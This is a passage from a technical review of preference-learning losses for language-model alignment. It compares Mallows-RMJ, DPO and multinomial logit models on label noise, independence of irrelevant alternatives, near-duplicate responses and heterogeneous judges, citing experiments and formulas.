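| Top-$k$ ranking | $w\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(\lvert S\rvert-i)\,\sigma(\hat r_{i+1}-\hat r_i)+\sum_{j\text{ unlisted}}\sigma(\hat r_j-\hat r_k)\Big]$ |

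If someone chooses A in the running example, the loss is $0.693\times[\sigma(-0.5)+\sigma(-1)]=0.693\times(0.378+0.269)=0.448$. If someone ranks A above B and leaves C unranked, A's lead over B counts twice and B's lead over C counts once. Both leads are 0.5, so the loss is $0.693\times3\times0.378=0.785$. The exact losses, without their constants, would be zero in both cases, because the policy already ranks the responses in the right order.

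### What the smoothing changes

Tang and Feng describe the sigmoid as an approximation that makes training stable and also rewards the policy for ranking responses confidently. The smoothed loss therefore depends on the size of the rewards again. If A's reward rises from 1 to 3, the exact loss on a record where A was chosen doesn't change, but the smoothed loss falls from 0.448 to 0.085.

The smoothed loss is no longer an exact negative log-likelihood. With the original denominator of 1.75, the smoothed losses would give A, B and C choice probabilities of 0.365, 0.286 and 0.224, which add up to 0.87. To make them add up to 1, the denominator would have to vary with the rewards, and then it could not be left out of the loss.

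For pairs, including the correct denominator gives

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(w(x)\tanh(m/2)\big),$$

where $m$ is DPO's margin. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, this probability never exceeds $1/(1+\phi)$, the majority in the original model. With $\phi=0.5$ and a 60% majority, the corrected likelihood is highest at a margin of 1.34.

The loss that Tang and Feng use has no such finite optimum. If a share $p$ of judges prefer A to C, its average over their records is

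$$w\,\big[(1-p)+(2p-1)\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

For any $p$ above one half, this loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The best margin is therefore infinite whether the majority is 51% or 99%, whereas DPO's is infinite only when all the judges agree. When the judges split evenly, every margin is equally good. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a general version for classification. For the family of losses that includes the sigmoid, the best score depends only on whether $p$ exceeds one half, so one can't recover $p$ from it.

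The same is true of larger choice sets. For A, B and C with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the smoothed Mallows-RMJ loss is lowest when both gaps are infinite, whereas the multinomial logit loss is lowest at finite gaps. As with DPO on unanimous records, the best Mallows-RMJ gaps stay infinite whatever the value of $\beta$.

This suits the Mallows-RMJ model in one respect, because the model assumes the same majority for every pair of responses to a prompt, which leaves only the order to learn. But the exact loss is the same for every margin with the right sign, and only the smoothed loss favours infinite margins.

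Training stops long before the margins reach infinity, so the size of the majority still affects them. The average push on a margin is $w(2p-1)\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which at the same margin is three times as strong for an 80% majority as for a 60% one. If margins moved independently, the pair with the 60% majority would be at about 0.9 when the pair with the 80% majority reached 2. A trained policy's margins may therefore reflect how much people agree, but they also depend on the learning rate and the number of steps.

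Dispersion also plays a different role, because $w(x)$ multiplies the entire loss for a prompt, unlike the factor in MallowsPO's theta loss. At any given margin, a prompt with a factor of 1.16 gets a margin gradient 1.38 times as large as one with a factor of 0.84. If the policy could fit each prompt separately, $\phi$ would not affect the final result. It matters because prompts share parameters, so those with larger factors have more influence when prompts conflict.

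### What a top-k record adds at first

Early in training, the top-$k$ loss can push a listed response down as much as the unlisted ones. Every implicit reward starts at zero, so the slope of the sigmoid is one quarter in every comparison. Suppose someone picks the best two of five responses in order. In units of $\beta w$, the comparison with the winner pushes the second response down by $4\times\tfrac14$, and the comparisons with the three unlisted responses push it up by $3\times\tfrac14$. The net push is $-\tfrac14$, the same as for each unlisted response.

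The same cancellation happens at every listed place below the first, because the weights $\lvert S\rvert-i$ fall by one from each place to the next. The first gradient from a top-$k$ record is therefore the same as that from a record that names only the winner. Plackett-Luce, however, pushes the second response up by $0.55\beta$ and each unlisted one down by $0.45\beta$ from the first step.

The rest of the ranking starts to matter once the winner leads the other responses. When it leads them all by 1, the net push on the second response is −0.04, while each unlisted response still gets −0.25. In the running example, though, the record "A, then B" still pushes B and C down equally, by $0.163\beta$ each, because A leads B by as much as B leads C.

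### How the gradient differs from DPO's

For a pair, a training step on the smoothed loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other in proportion to $w\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$. This is DPO's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, multiplied by $w$ and by $\sigma(m)$, the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice.

| Margin | DPO | Smoothed Mallows-RMJ, before multiplying by $w$ |
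|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The two losses behave almost identically on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. They differ most on pairs with large negative margins, where DPO's gradient is largest and the smoothed loss's gradient is close to zero. Tang and Feng point out that their loss concentrates on close comparisons, which they consider harder and more informative. Their loss also gives as little weight to pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly by a wide margin as to those it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

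Every margin starts at zero, so a pair's margin reaches −4 only if training on other records moves the policy against the pair's label. The label may be wrong and conflict with many correct ones, or it may be right and the policy may have learned something false, such as favouring long answers. The smoothed loss gives the pair little weight in both cases.

### Why the sigmoid loss tolerates random errors

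Suppose each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ below one half of being flipped, regardless of the pair. Since $\sigma(m)=1-\sigma(-m)$, the expected loss on a pair, without $w$, becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon.$$

Random flips scale the loss down and add a constant, so they don't move its minimum, whatever the network can represent. This holds for any loss whose values at $m$ and $-m$ add up to a constant, which researchers call a *symmetric* loss. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proved the result for classification with the sigmoid loss. *RoLNiP* (2023) applied the condition to noisy pairwise comparisons and noted that the logarithmic loss, which DPO uses, does not satisfy it.

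The best-of-set loss meets the symmetry condition for several classes, which *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) defines as the losses for all possible labels adding up to a constant. In the running example, the losses for choosing A, B and C are 0.448, 0.693 and 0.938, which add up to $3\times0.693$. The total is the same for any rewards because each pair of responses contributes $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. According to *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), such a loss tolerates uniform errors up to a rate of $(K-1)/K$ with $K$ classes, which would be 80% for five responses. But this assumes that a mistaken judge is as likely to pick the worst response as the second best. Symmetric losses also usually underfit, according to the same paper.

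Random label flips change DPO's optimum. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) shows that they move DPO's target probability from $p$ to $p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon$. With 20% of labels flipped, an 80% majority becomes 68%, and the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75. However, the new probability is always on the same side of one half as the old one, so if each margin could take its best value, DPO would still order every pair correctly, but with margins that are too small. In theory, the smoothed loss has an advantage only when the network cannot give every pair its best margin or has too few records to average out the errors, and both are usually true in real training.

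### Experiments with flipped labels

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, tested a loss that is identical to pairwise Mallows-RMJ with the same $\phi$ for every prompt. They derived it from classification theory, not from a ranking model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets after flipping some labels at random. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent.

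| Labels flipped | Anthropic dialogue: DPO | Anthropic dialogue: sigmoid | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 84.4 | 58.3 | 63.5 |
| 30% | 81.5 | 83.9 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| 40% | 79.6 | 82.1 | 55.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss did better in every condition, and its lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points on the dialogue data and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. More than half of each final lead was present before anyone flipped a label. Errors already in the datasets could explain this, since Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports that over 25% of the Anthropic feedback is inconsistent. Alternatively, the sigmoid loss may suit these models for reasons unrelated to noise. The win rates are averages over ten rounds of sampling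 answers, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Nishimori and colleagues also prove that the policy with the lowest sigmoid loss has a higher average true reward than the reference policy, even with flipped labels. The proof needs only the order of the rewards to be right. It assumes unlimited data that cover every pair of responses, and it doesn't establish how large the improvement will be.

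Liang and colleagues mix the sigmoid loss with DPO's, with 14 times as much weight on the sigmoid part in their main experiments. They keep some of DPO's loss because the sigmoid's optimum is all or nothing, and they argue that a softer target could help avoid discrimination against minorities. A mistake and a minority opinion look the same in a single record, so a loss that ignores mistakes will tend to ignore minority opinions too. DPO's heavier weight on misordered pairs may also be useful when the labels are clean. At a margin of −4, the mixed loss has 31% of its maximum weight, compared with 7% for the pure sigmoid.

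Their results with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model suggest that robustness to label noise may come with slightly worse performance when no noise is added. In that case, the mixed loss won 89.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and DPO won 90.6%. The mixed loss led by 87.6% to 86.2% with 20% of labels flipped, and by 86.3% to 82.7% with 40% flipped. The DPO figure without added noise is a published result for another team's model, so the gap may reflect differences in training. In Nishimori and colleagues' tests, the same kind of mixed loss beat DPO even on unaltered labels.

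A bounded loss can also handle wrong labels badly if it is not symmetric. In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' experiments on four small classification datasets, one such loss did about as badly as the logistic loss when they corrupted the labels heavily. On one dataset, both reached a balanced accuracy of about 73%, against 81% for the symmetric sigmoid loss. This is some reason to prefer Tang and Feng's simplified loss to the corrected likelihood with the tanh, which is bounded but not symmetric. No experiment has compared the two on language models.

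### Mislabelled pairs and large errors

Fujisawa and colleagues set a stronger requirement than a stable optimum under random flips. The influence of a mislabelled pair must fall to zero as the pair becomes more extreme, a property statisticians call *redescending*. They prove that DPO, IPO and three variants designed for noisy labels all lack it. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies DPO's weight on a pair by $\sigma(m)^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. With $\gamma=1$, the resulting weight is exactly that of the smoothed Mallows-RMJ loss before multiplying by $w$. The correspondence covers only the weight, because their proof assumes a well-defined optimum, which the smoothed loss may not have at finite margins.

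However, the smoothed loss corrects the policy's own mistakes slowly. If a correctly labelled pair has a margin of −4 and the margin could move independently, the smoothed loss would need about 13 times as many small steps as DPO to bring it back to zero, even with $w=1$. The slowdown could matter most for records of rare but serious problems, since few other records would push in the same direction.

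DPO may not make much use of its heavier weight on such pairs, however. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked models of three sizes during DPO training on the Anthropic data. DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking before it began to overfit, and mostly widened the gap on pairs that were already right. The study ranks responses by the policy's probabilities, so a wrongly ranked pair need not have a negative margin. *FocalPO* (2025) lowers the weight of pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order, and it outperformed DPO. Giving large errors less weight therefore seems to do less harm than the gradient weights suggest, at least to average benchmark scores.

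The protection against bad labels also has limits. Tang and Feng suggest that reliance on order may help explain their good results, but none of their experiments varies the amount of label noise. Nishimori and colleagues caution that their theory assumes label errors don't depend on the pair, whereas people are more likely to mislabel two similar responses than two very different ones. If similar responses also have similar implicit rewards, their margins are near zero, where the smoothed loss weights pairs most heavily. *PORT* (2026) instead weights individual tokens to reduce the bias that wrong labels introduce into the gradient.

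## What does each model assume about people, and do people behave that way?

Unlike the multinomial logit, Mallows-RMJ does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). With $\phi=0.5$ and a central ranking of A, B, C, the odds of people choosing A over C are 2 to 1 when they see only those two responses and 4 to 1 when they also see B. Each additional response ranked between A and C doubles the odds again, while a response ranked above both or below both leaves them unchanged.

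### Red buses, blue buses and paraphrases

The usual objection to IIA is an example about commuting, which Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* gives with a car, a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take the red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. The drivers have no reason to change, so the car should keep 50% of commuters and each colour of bus should get 25%. But IIA keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the blue bus is just as attractive as the red one. The multinomial logit therefore predicts a third for each, which would require a sixth of all commuters to switch from driving to the bus.

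*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a version with text. The messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at someone's favourite pet. Adding "feline", a synonym for "cat", should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but under the multinomial logit it does. Language models often produce near-copies like these, since several samples for one prompt may make the same point in slightly different words.

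Suppose people prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and that anyone offered two copies of a response picks between them at random. The table shows what happens when a copy is added to the choice set.

| Choice set | Share to predict | Multinomial logit | Mallows-RMJ | What people would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A, copy of A, B | B | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.333 |
| A, B, copy of B | A | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.667 |

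Mallows-RMJ is closer to the truth than the multinomial logit when the copy is of the less popular response, and further from it when the copy is of the more popular one. The difference grows with the number of copies. With ten copies of B, A's share is 17% under the multinomial logit and still just over 50% under Mallows-RMJ. With ten copies of A, B's share is 4.8% under the multinomial logit and 0.05% under Mallows-RMJ. Feng and Tang assume that everyone has a strict order, so Mallows-RMJ also has to rank one copy above the other, and the upper copy gets twice the share of the lower one. Dropping IIA doesn't solve the duplicates problem here, because Mallows-RMJ lets other responses change the odds according to their position in the ranking, not their similarity.

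### How near-copies can reverse a reward

Xu and colleagues show that when the model gets the shares wrong, the trained policy may also prefer the wrong response. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer, 40% want another, and nobody cares about the wording. If a choice set contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the majority splits its choices and the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The multinomial logit loss fits these shares by giving the minority's answer a reward $\log\frac43$, or 0.29, higher than the others. With one answer of each kind, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the popular answer would get the higher reward.

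The Mallows-RMJ losses lead to the same mistake. The exact loss is smallest when the central ranking orders the answers by their shares, which puts the minority's answer first. If the two popular answers have the same reward, the smoothed loss keeps falling as the reward of the minority's answer rises further above theirs, so minimising it widens the gap in the wrong direction without limit.

Xu and colleagues generalise the example to choice sets that a language model samples at random. Let $q$ be the probability that the model writes an answer of the popular kind, and $n$ the size of the choice set. With enough data, both RLHF and DPO using the multinomial logit loss put all their probability on the minority's kind of answer if the majority is smaller than

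$$F=\frac{q-q^{\,n}}{1-q^{\,n}-(1-q)^{\,n}}.$$

This threshold is the average proportion of popular answers in the choice sets that contain both kinds. For pairs it is always one half, so any majority is enough. If $q$ is 0.8, the majority has to be at least 60% with three answers, 66% with four and 78% with ten. With more than two answers, the threshold rises as the starting model writes popular answers more often, because those answers compete with one another. The same calculation for the smoothed Mallows-RMJ loss gives the same threshold.

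Xu and colleagues also tried it with real text, using a prompt that asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 added some information about him. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more 70% of the time. The judges picked an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time, however many answers they saw. Xu and colleagues then trained a small PaLM 2 reward model on 800 choices. When each choice set had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%, because the 70% that went to GPT-4 was divided among three answers. Each got about 23%, less than the 30% that went to GPT-3.5.

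The experiment used one prompt and a deliberately lopsided choice set, so it shows that the failure can happen in a real reward model but not how common it is. Ordinary datasets probably contain milder cases. For example, two of four samples from one model may have nearly the same meaning, and the rewards for both would then be somewhat too low.

Methods that use the policy's own probability as the reward have a related problem even with pairs. If 60% of judges prefer one idea to another, such a method trains the policy to make each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If the first idea has 10 possible wordings and the second has 100, the policy then expresses the first idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove this kind of result for SLiC and inclusive learning, and they expect it to favour long answers, which have more possible wordings.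 DPO avoids the problem on pairs because it fits the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, and the reference policy has already divided its probability among the wordings.

### Near-copies spread across pairs

A pairwise comparison has no third response that could change the odds, so a logit model with only two outcomes can never violate IIA (Purdue University lecture). But the mix of responses in a pairwise dataset can still change the result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when judges have different tastes and the dataset gains a near-copy of one response.

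If the data contain every pair of responses equally often, the rewards fitted by a Bradley-Terry model rank the responses by average win rate, the share of comparisons each one wins against all the others. This is close to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place on every ballot. A response's average win rate depends on its opponents, so adding more opponents of one kind can change the order.

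For example, suppose 60% of people rank A first and the other 40% rank it last, and 75% of people prefer B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 57.5% and C wins 32.5%, so A gets the highest reward. Adding a copy of C leaves A at 60% but raises B to 63%, because B gains another weak opponent. B now gets the highest reward, although 60% of people still prefer A to B.

In social-choice theory, a voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding copies of a candidate cannot change the outcome. The Borda count is not independent of clones, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning isn't either. The example shows this failure and also violates the Condorcet criterion, under which an option that wins a majority against every rival should come first.

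*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a similar reversal in simulated RLHF. With two options, the trained policy almost always chose the one that most people preferred. When a third option was added to the data, the policy switched almost entirely to the less popular of the original two. The paper calls this a failure of IIA in the sense used for elections, which requires that a group's decision between two options not depend on a third. This can fail even if every individual's choices satisfy IIA. The paper also tested *maximal lotteries*, a voting method that chooses a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats on average in majority votes. Under this method, the majority's favourite had a probability close to 1 with and without the third option.

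Mallows-RMJ has an advantage here. On pairs, its exact loss counts the comparisons that a ranking gets wrong, so the best ranking contradicts the fewest judgements. Voting theorists call this Kemeny's rule. A response that wins a majority against every rival always comes first under this rule, so A stays on top however many copies of C the dataset contains. In the example, the smoothed loss leads to the same order if each response's reward can vary independently. No experiment has yet tested whether this happens in a trained language model, where responses share parameters. The advantage also applies only to pairs, since Mallows-RMJ goes wrong when one choice set contains two copies of a popular answer.

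Procaccia and colleagues keep Bradley-Terry but change the weight of each comparison. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the proportion of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data, and a comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. For example, responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response gives the two copies a combined weight of 0.42 and the other responses 0.34 and 0.24, so the copies mostly share one response's influence instead of doubling it. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, small enough differences between copies have only a small effect on the rewards, provided that people also value similar texts similarly.

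To test weighted training, Procaccia and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to describe Paris and to act as judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest after they added near-copies. Weighted training gave roughly the same rewards on both datasets. They point out that real descriptions of Paris may not fall into such neat categories, and that nobody knows how common harmful near-copies are. Their theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, while in practice a freshly generated response often appears in only one. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option.

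### Tests on human choices

Economists have tested IIA for decades. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1984) describes two tests. One compares the rewards estimated from full choice sets with those estimated after leaving out some options, which should differ only by chance if IIA holds. The other fits a more general model, the *nested logit*, and checks whether it fits the data significantly better than the multinomial logit.

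A nested logit puts similar options in groups called nests. Buses could form one nest and the car another. The model assumes people first choose a nest and then an option within it, so a blue bus takes passengers from the red bus and not from the car. IIA still holds inside each nest but not necessarily across nests. But analysts have usually proposed the nests by intuition, which would be impractical for millions of prompts.

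*On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) presents an algorithm for finding the nests and statistical tests of IIA on several datasets. In a later talk, *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice* (2017), Tomkins described applications to clicks on Japanese restaurants, the genres that listeners played next on a music service, and transport. On whether IIA holds, he said "Sometimes yes, sometimes no", and he recommended checking each new kind of data before using the multinomial logit.

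An apparent violation has at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies. One is that the population contains several groups. Tomkins gives an example in which half the users want the second of three items, a quarter want the first, and a quarter want the third but like the first almost as much. If the third item is removed, its supporters choose the first, so the odds of choosing the first item over the second change from 1:2 to 1:1 even though no one's tastes have changed. A mixture of choice models can describe such a population.

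Another possible cause of IIA violations is that the other options affect how a person sees the choice. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) tested for this in two online surveys, in which people judged which of several items was most similar to a given one. Both surveys gave strong evidence against IIA, and people violated it about as much in randomly generated choice sets as in sets designed to cause violations. A further test found no sign of distinct groups of people, so the options themselves probably influenced the judgements. Mixtures don't fully solve this kind of problem, because in any mixture of fixed rankings, adding a response can never raise another response's share, whereas a change in how people see the choice could. However, judging similarity is a different task from judging which text is better.

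The third cause is how the data were collected. If a website shows vegetarian restaurants mainly to vegetarians, their choices may look as if the list had changed their tastes. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) proves that matching options to people in this way can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even when every person has fixed preferences. It also found strong evidence of the problem in two transport datasets that researchers, including Benson and colleagues, often use to demonstrate context effects. Some of the published evidence against IIA may therefore reflect who saw which options. Developers can avoid this problem in preference data by assigning responses to judges at random.

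According to *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020), a test that reliably detects every kind of violation needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options, so no test can settle the matter for language models in general. Testing for one specific violation is much easier. For preference data, an experiment could show people two responses, with and without a paraphrase of one of them, and compare the odds of choosing one original response over the other. This would test both the multinomial logit and Mallows-RMJ, because they predict different shifts in those odds.

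### Language models as judges

Many preference labels now come from language models, so their choices matter too. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve language models choices between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a risk level. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), this addition should not change the odds between the original two.

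The odds changed for every model. On an index that equals 1 when the odds stay the same, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to odds changing by a factor of 1.17, down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a factor of about 15. GPT-4o scored 0.30. Buchanan and Foster suspect that position bias contributes, since models that strongly favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its label often had low scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was one exception, scoring 0.80 despite an extreme position bias.

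This result counts against Mallows-RMJ as much as against the multinomial logit. The third portfolio was worse than the other two, so it belongs at the bottom of the ranking, and Mallows-RMJ also predicts that adding an option there doesn't change the odds between the others. Neither model allows for position bias.

The order of the models' preferences was more stable than their strength. All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one with a lower return and higher risk, and their pairwise choices seldom formed a cycle. Buchanan and Foster conclude that an irrelevant option mostly changes how strongly a model prefers one portfolio, which affects the choice only when two portfolios are nearly equal. This gives some support for using a loss based on order when the labels come from a language model. But the models judged portfolios, not text, and answered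 with a single token without reasoning first, so a model that reasons before comparing essays might behave differently.

### Does the size of a preference matter?

Unlike the multinomial logit, Mallows-RMJ predicts that, for a given prompt, the same share of people will prefer the better response in every pair. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because it means that just as many people would prefer response A to a response that is nearly as good as would prefer A to gibberish.

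Buchanan and Foster's experiments provide indirect evidence on this. For the seven language models with public weights, they could read off the log-odds of each choice. A simple formula based on differences in return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in these log-odds. The language models' choices were therefore more decisive when the portfolios differed more, as the multinomial logit assumes and Mallows-RMJ does not.

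Whether a loss needs this information depends on what the rewards are for. If a developer generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters. If the developer trains a policy with a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter too. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities and $\beta$ is 0.5. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best policy produces A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. If A's reward rises to 3, the order is the same but the best policy produces A 99% of the time.

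The size of the reward differences also matters when a policy cannot produce the best response reliably. Suppose one policy always writes B, and another writes A half the time and C half the time. If B's reward is 0.5, the two policies are equally good on average. If B's reward is 0.9, the first is clearly better. The order A, B, C is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to choose between the policies. Choices like this arise with capable but erratic models.

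So there is a case for learning reward gaps, provided that they reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another. They may not when people's preferences differ, because Bradley-Terry infers the gap from how the judges split. An 80% majority for A over C could come from people who all mildly prefer A and sometimes choose C, or from a population in which 80% are certain about A and 20% about C. Both give a gap of 1.39.

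Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always resolve this ambiguity. Even with only two judges and unlimited comparisons, the error in estimating their average reward can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose people choose A over C 73% of the time. Both judges might have a reward gap of 1, or one might have a gap of 10 and almost always choose A, while the other has a gap of −0.15 and chooses C slightly more often. The average gap is 1 in the first case and 4.9 in the second, but the comparisons look the same unless the dataset records who made them.

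When judges differ, it is safer to read a fitted reward gap as a measure of how many people prefer a response than of how strongly they prefer it. The multinomial logit uses more information than Mallows-RMJ, but part of that information reflects agreement rather than strength of preference, which narrows the difference between the two models.

### One ranking for a divided population

In their basic forms, the multinomial logit model summarises everyone's preferences with one set of rewards, and the Mallows model with one ranking. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. B is a compromise that nobody ranks last. If people choose only their favourite, A gets 60% of the choices, C gets 40% and B gets none. Neither model fitted to these choices reflects this compromise, and both put B last. The multinomial logit loss pushes B's reward down without limit,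 and the best central ranking under Mallows-RMJ is A, C, B, although 60% of people prefer B to C.

Feng and Tang acknowledge this limitation. Their model has one peak, so it works best when the population has an approximate consensus, and they warn that it tends to understate how much people differ. To address this, they use a mixture in which each person belongs to one of several clusters, and each cluster has its own central ranking and dispersion parameter $\phi$. An algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each cluster and refitting the clusters. With enough clusters and values of $\phi$ close to zero, such a mixture can approximate any distribution of rankings.

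Feng and Tang tested it on a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They used 4,000 people's rankings for training and the other 1,000 for testing. From each ranking, they worked out which sushi the person would pick from a given choice set. In one version of the experiment, the training data contained only choices from all ten kinds. In another, the data also contained choices from two sets of six. The models then predicted choices from every pair, or from every set of two or more. Each model had between 1 and 15 clusters.

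Mallows-RMJ compared favourably with both a Kendall-based Mallows model and the multinomial logit on the likelihood of the test choices. The Kendall-based model's performance was hurt by its fitting method, which could return quite different results from the same data. The multinomial logit overfitted, especially when it was trained only on choices from the full set of ten. Adding clusters barely improved its fit to the training data, partly because a single multinomial logit can already match any ten shares exactly when all the choices come from one set.

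In a second test, Feng and Tang fitted Mallows-RMJ to people's first choices, then their top two, then their top three. The estimated central ranking was the same each time, while several versions of the Borda count gave different orders. This suggests the ranking is stable, although people could still fall into several groups with different preferences.

The sushi results are the best evidence that Mallows-RMJ can describe real human choices, but they come from conditions that suit the model. Thousands of people ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, none of which was a copy of another. The main test was predicting choices from many sets after seeing choices from very few, which favours a model with a rigid structure. A language-model dataset has different responses for each prompt and often only one judge per prompt, so clusters can only be estimated if people who agree on one prompt also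 tend to agree on others. The Mallows-RMJ losses that Tang and Feng use for language models fit one ranking per prompt.

### A mixture of preference strengths

The *mixed logit* is a mixture of multinomial logits in which the weights on different qualities vary from person to person. For example, one commuter may care mostly about cost and another about time. With suitable distributions of these weights, a mixed logit can approximate any model in which people choose the option with the highest random utility, so it can reproduce the red bus and blue bus pattern.

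Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring part of this idea to DPO. They treat $\beta$ as a random number and average the choice probability over its distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two responses' log-ratios of policy to reference policy. A large $\beta$ stands for a judge who distinguishes sharply between the responses, and a small one for a judge who is nearly indifferent. Training learns the distribution along with the policy. One version uses a log-normal distribution, which requires 16 random draws per update, and the other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula. They take 2% and 10% longer to train than DPO.

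Because $\beta$ is always positive, all the judges in this model prefer the same response and differ only in how consistently they choose it. Imai and colleagues say that they model the strength of preferences, not their direction. MixDPO therefore cannot represent a population in which 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer C. Extending it to larger choice sets would not fix the problem with near-copies, which arises because groups want different things.

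The researchers tested MixDPO on three datasets. PRISM contains the judgements of over 1,500 people with varied backgrounds, and Community Alignment was designed to bring out cultural differences. They expected less disagreement in the third, Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows win rates in per cent.

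| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic dialogue, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

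The log-normal version was never worse than DPO, but its lead was statistically significant only for Pythia on PRISM. The gamma version had significant gains for Pythia on PRISM and Community Alignment, and significant losses of 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's data. Those losses cast some doubt on the claim that MixDPO becomes ordinary DPO when people agree. The learned spread of $\beta$ did shrink on that dataset, but so did its average. A lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy, which might explain the losses.

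Imai and colleagues also report that on PRISM, MixDPO increased the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses for groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. This is encouraging, but a policy can widen these gaps just by moving further from its starting point, without matching more of the judges' preferences.

MixDPO's gains may not come from a better description of people. DPO used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, while MixDPO could adjust the scale during training. Averaging over $\beta$ also changes how much weight each pair gets. With the gamma version's starting values, a pair with a margin of −4 under DPO gets about a third of its DPO weight. As with the sigmoid loss, lower weights on badly misordered pairs could help for reasons unrelated to differences between judges.

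The learned distribution of $\beta$ is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the network could set the gap for each pair separately, any distribution of $\beta$ would fit the data equally well, since some gap would always produce the observed majority. Training can learn something about the spread of $\beta$ only because the network cannot do this, so the estimate depends on the network as well as on the judges. Data in which the same people judge many prompts would give the estimate a much firmer basis, because researchers could check whether some judges are more decisive than others and whether they disagree about which response is better.

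## Does a larger choice set tell more than pairs do?

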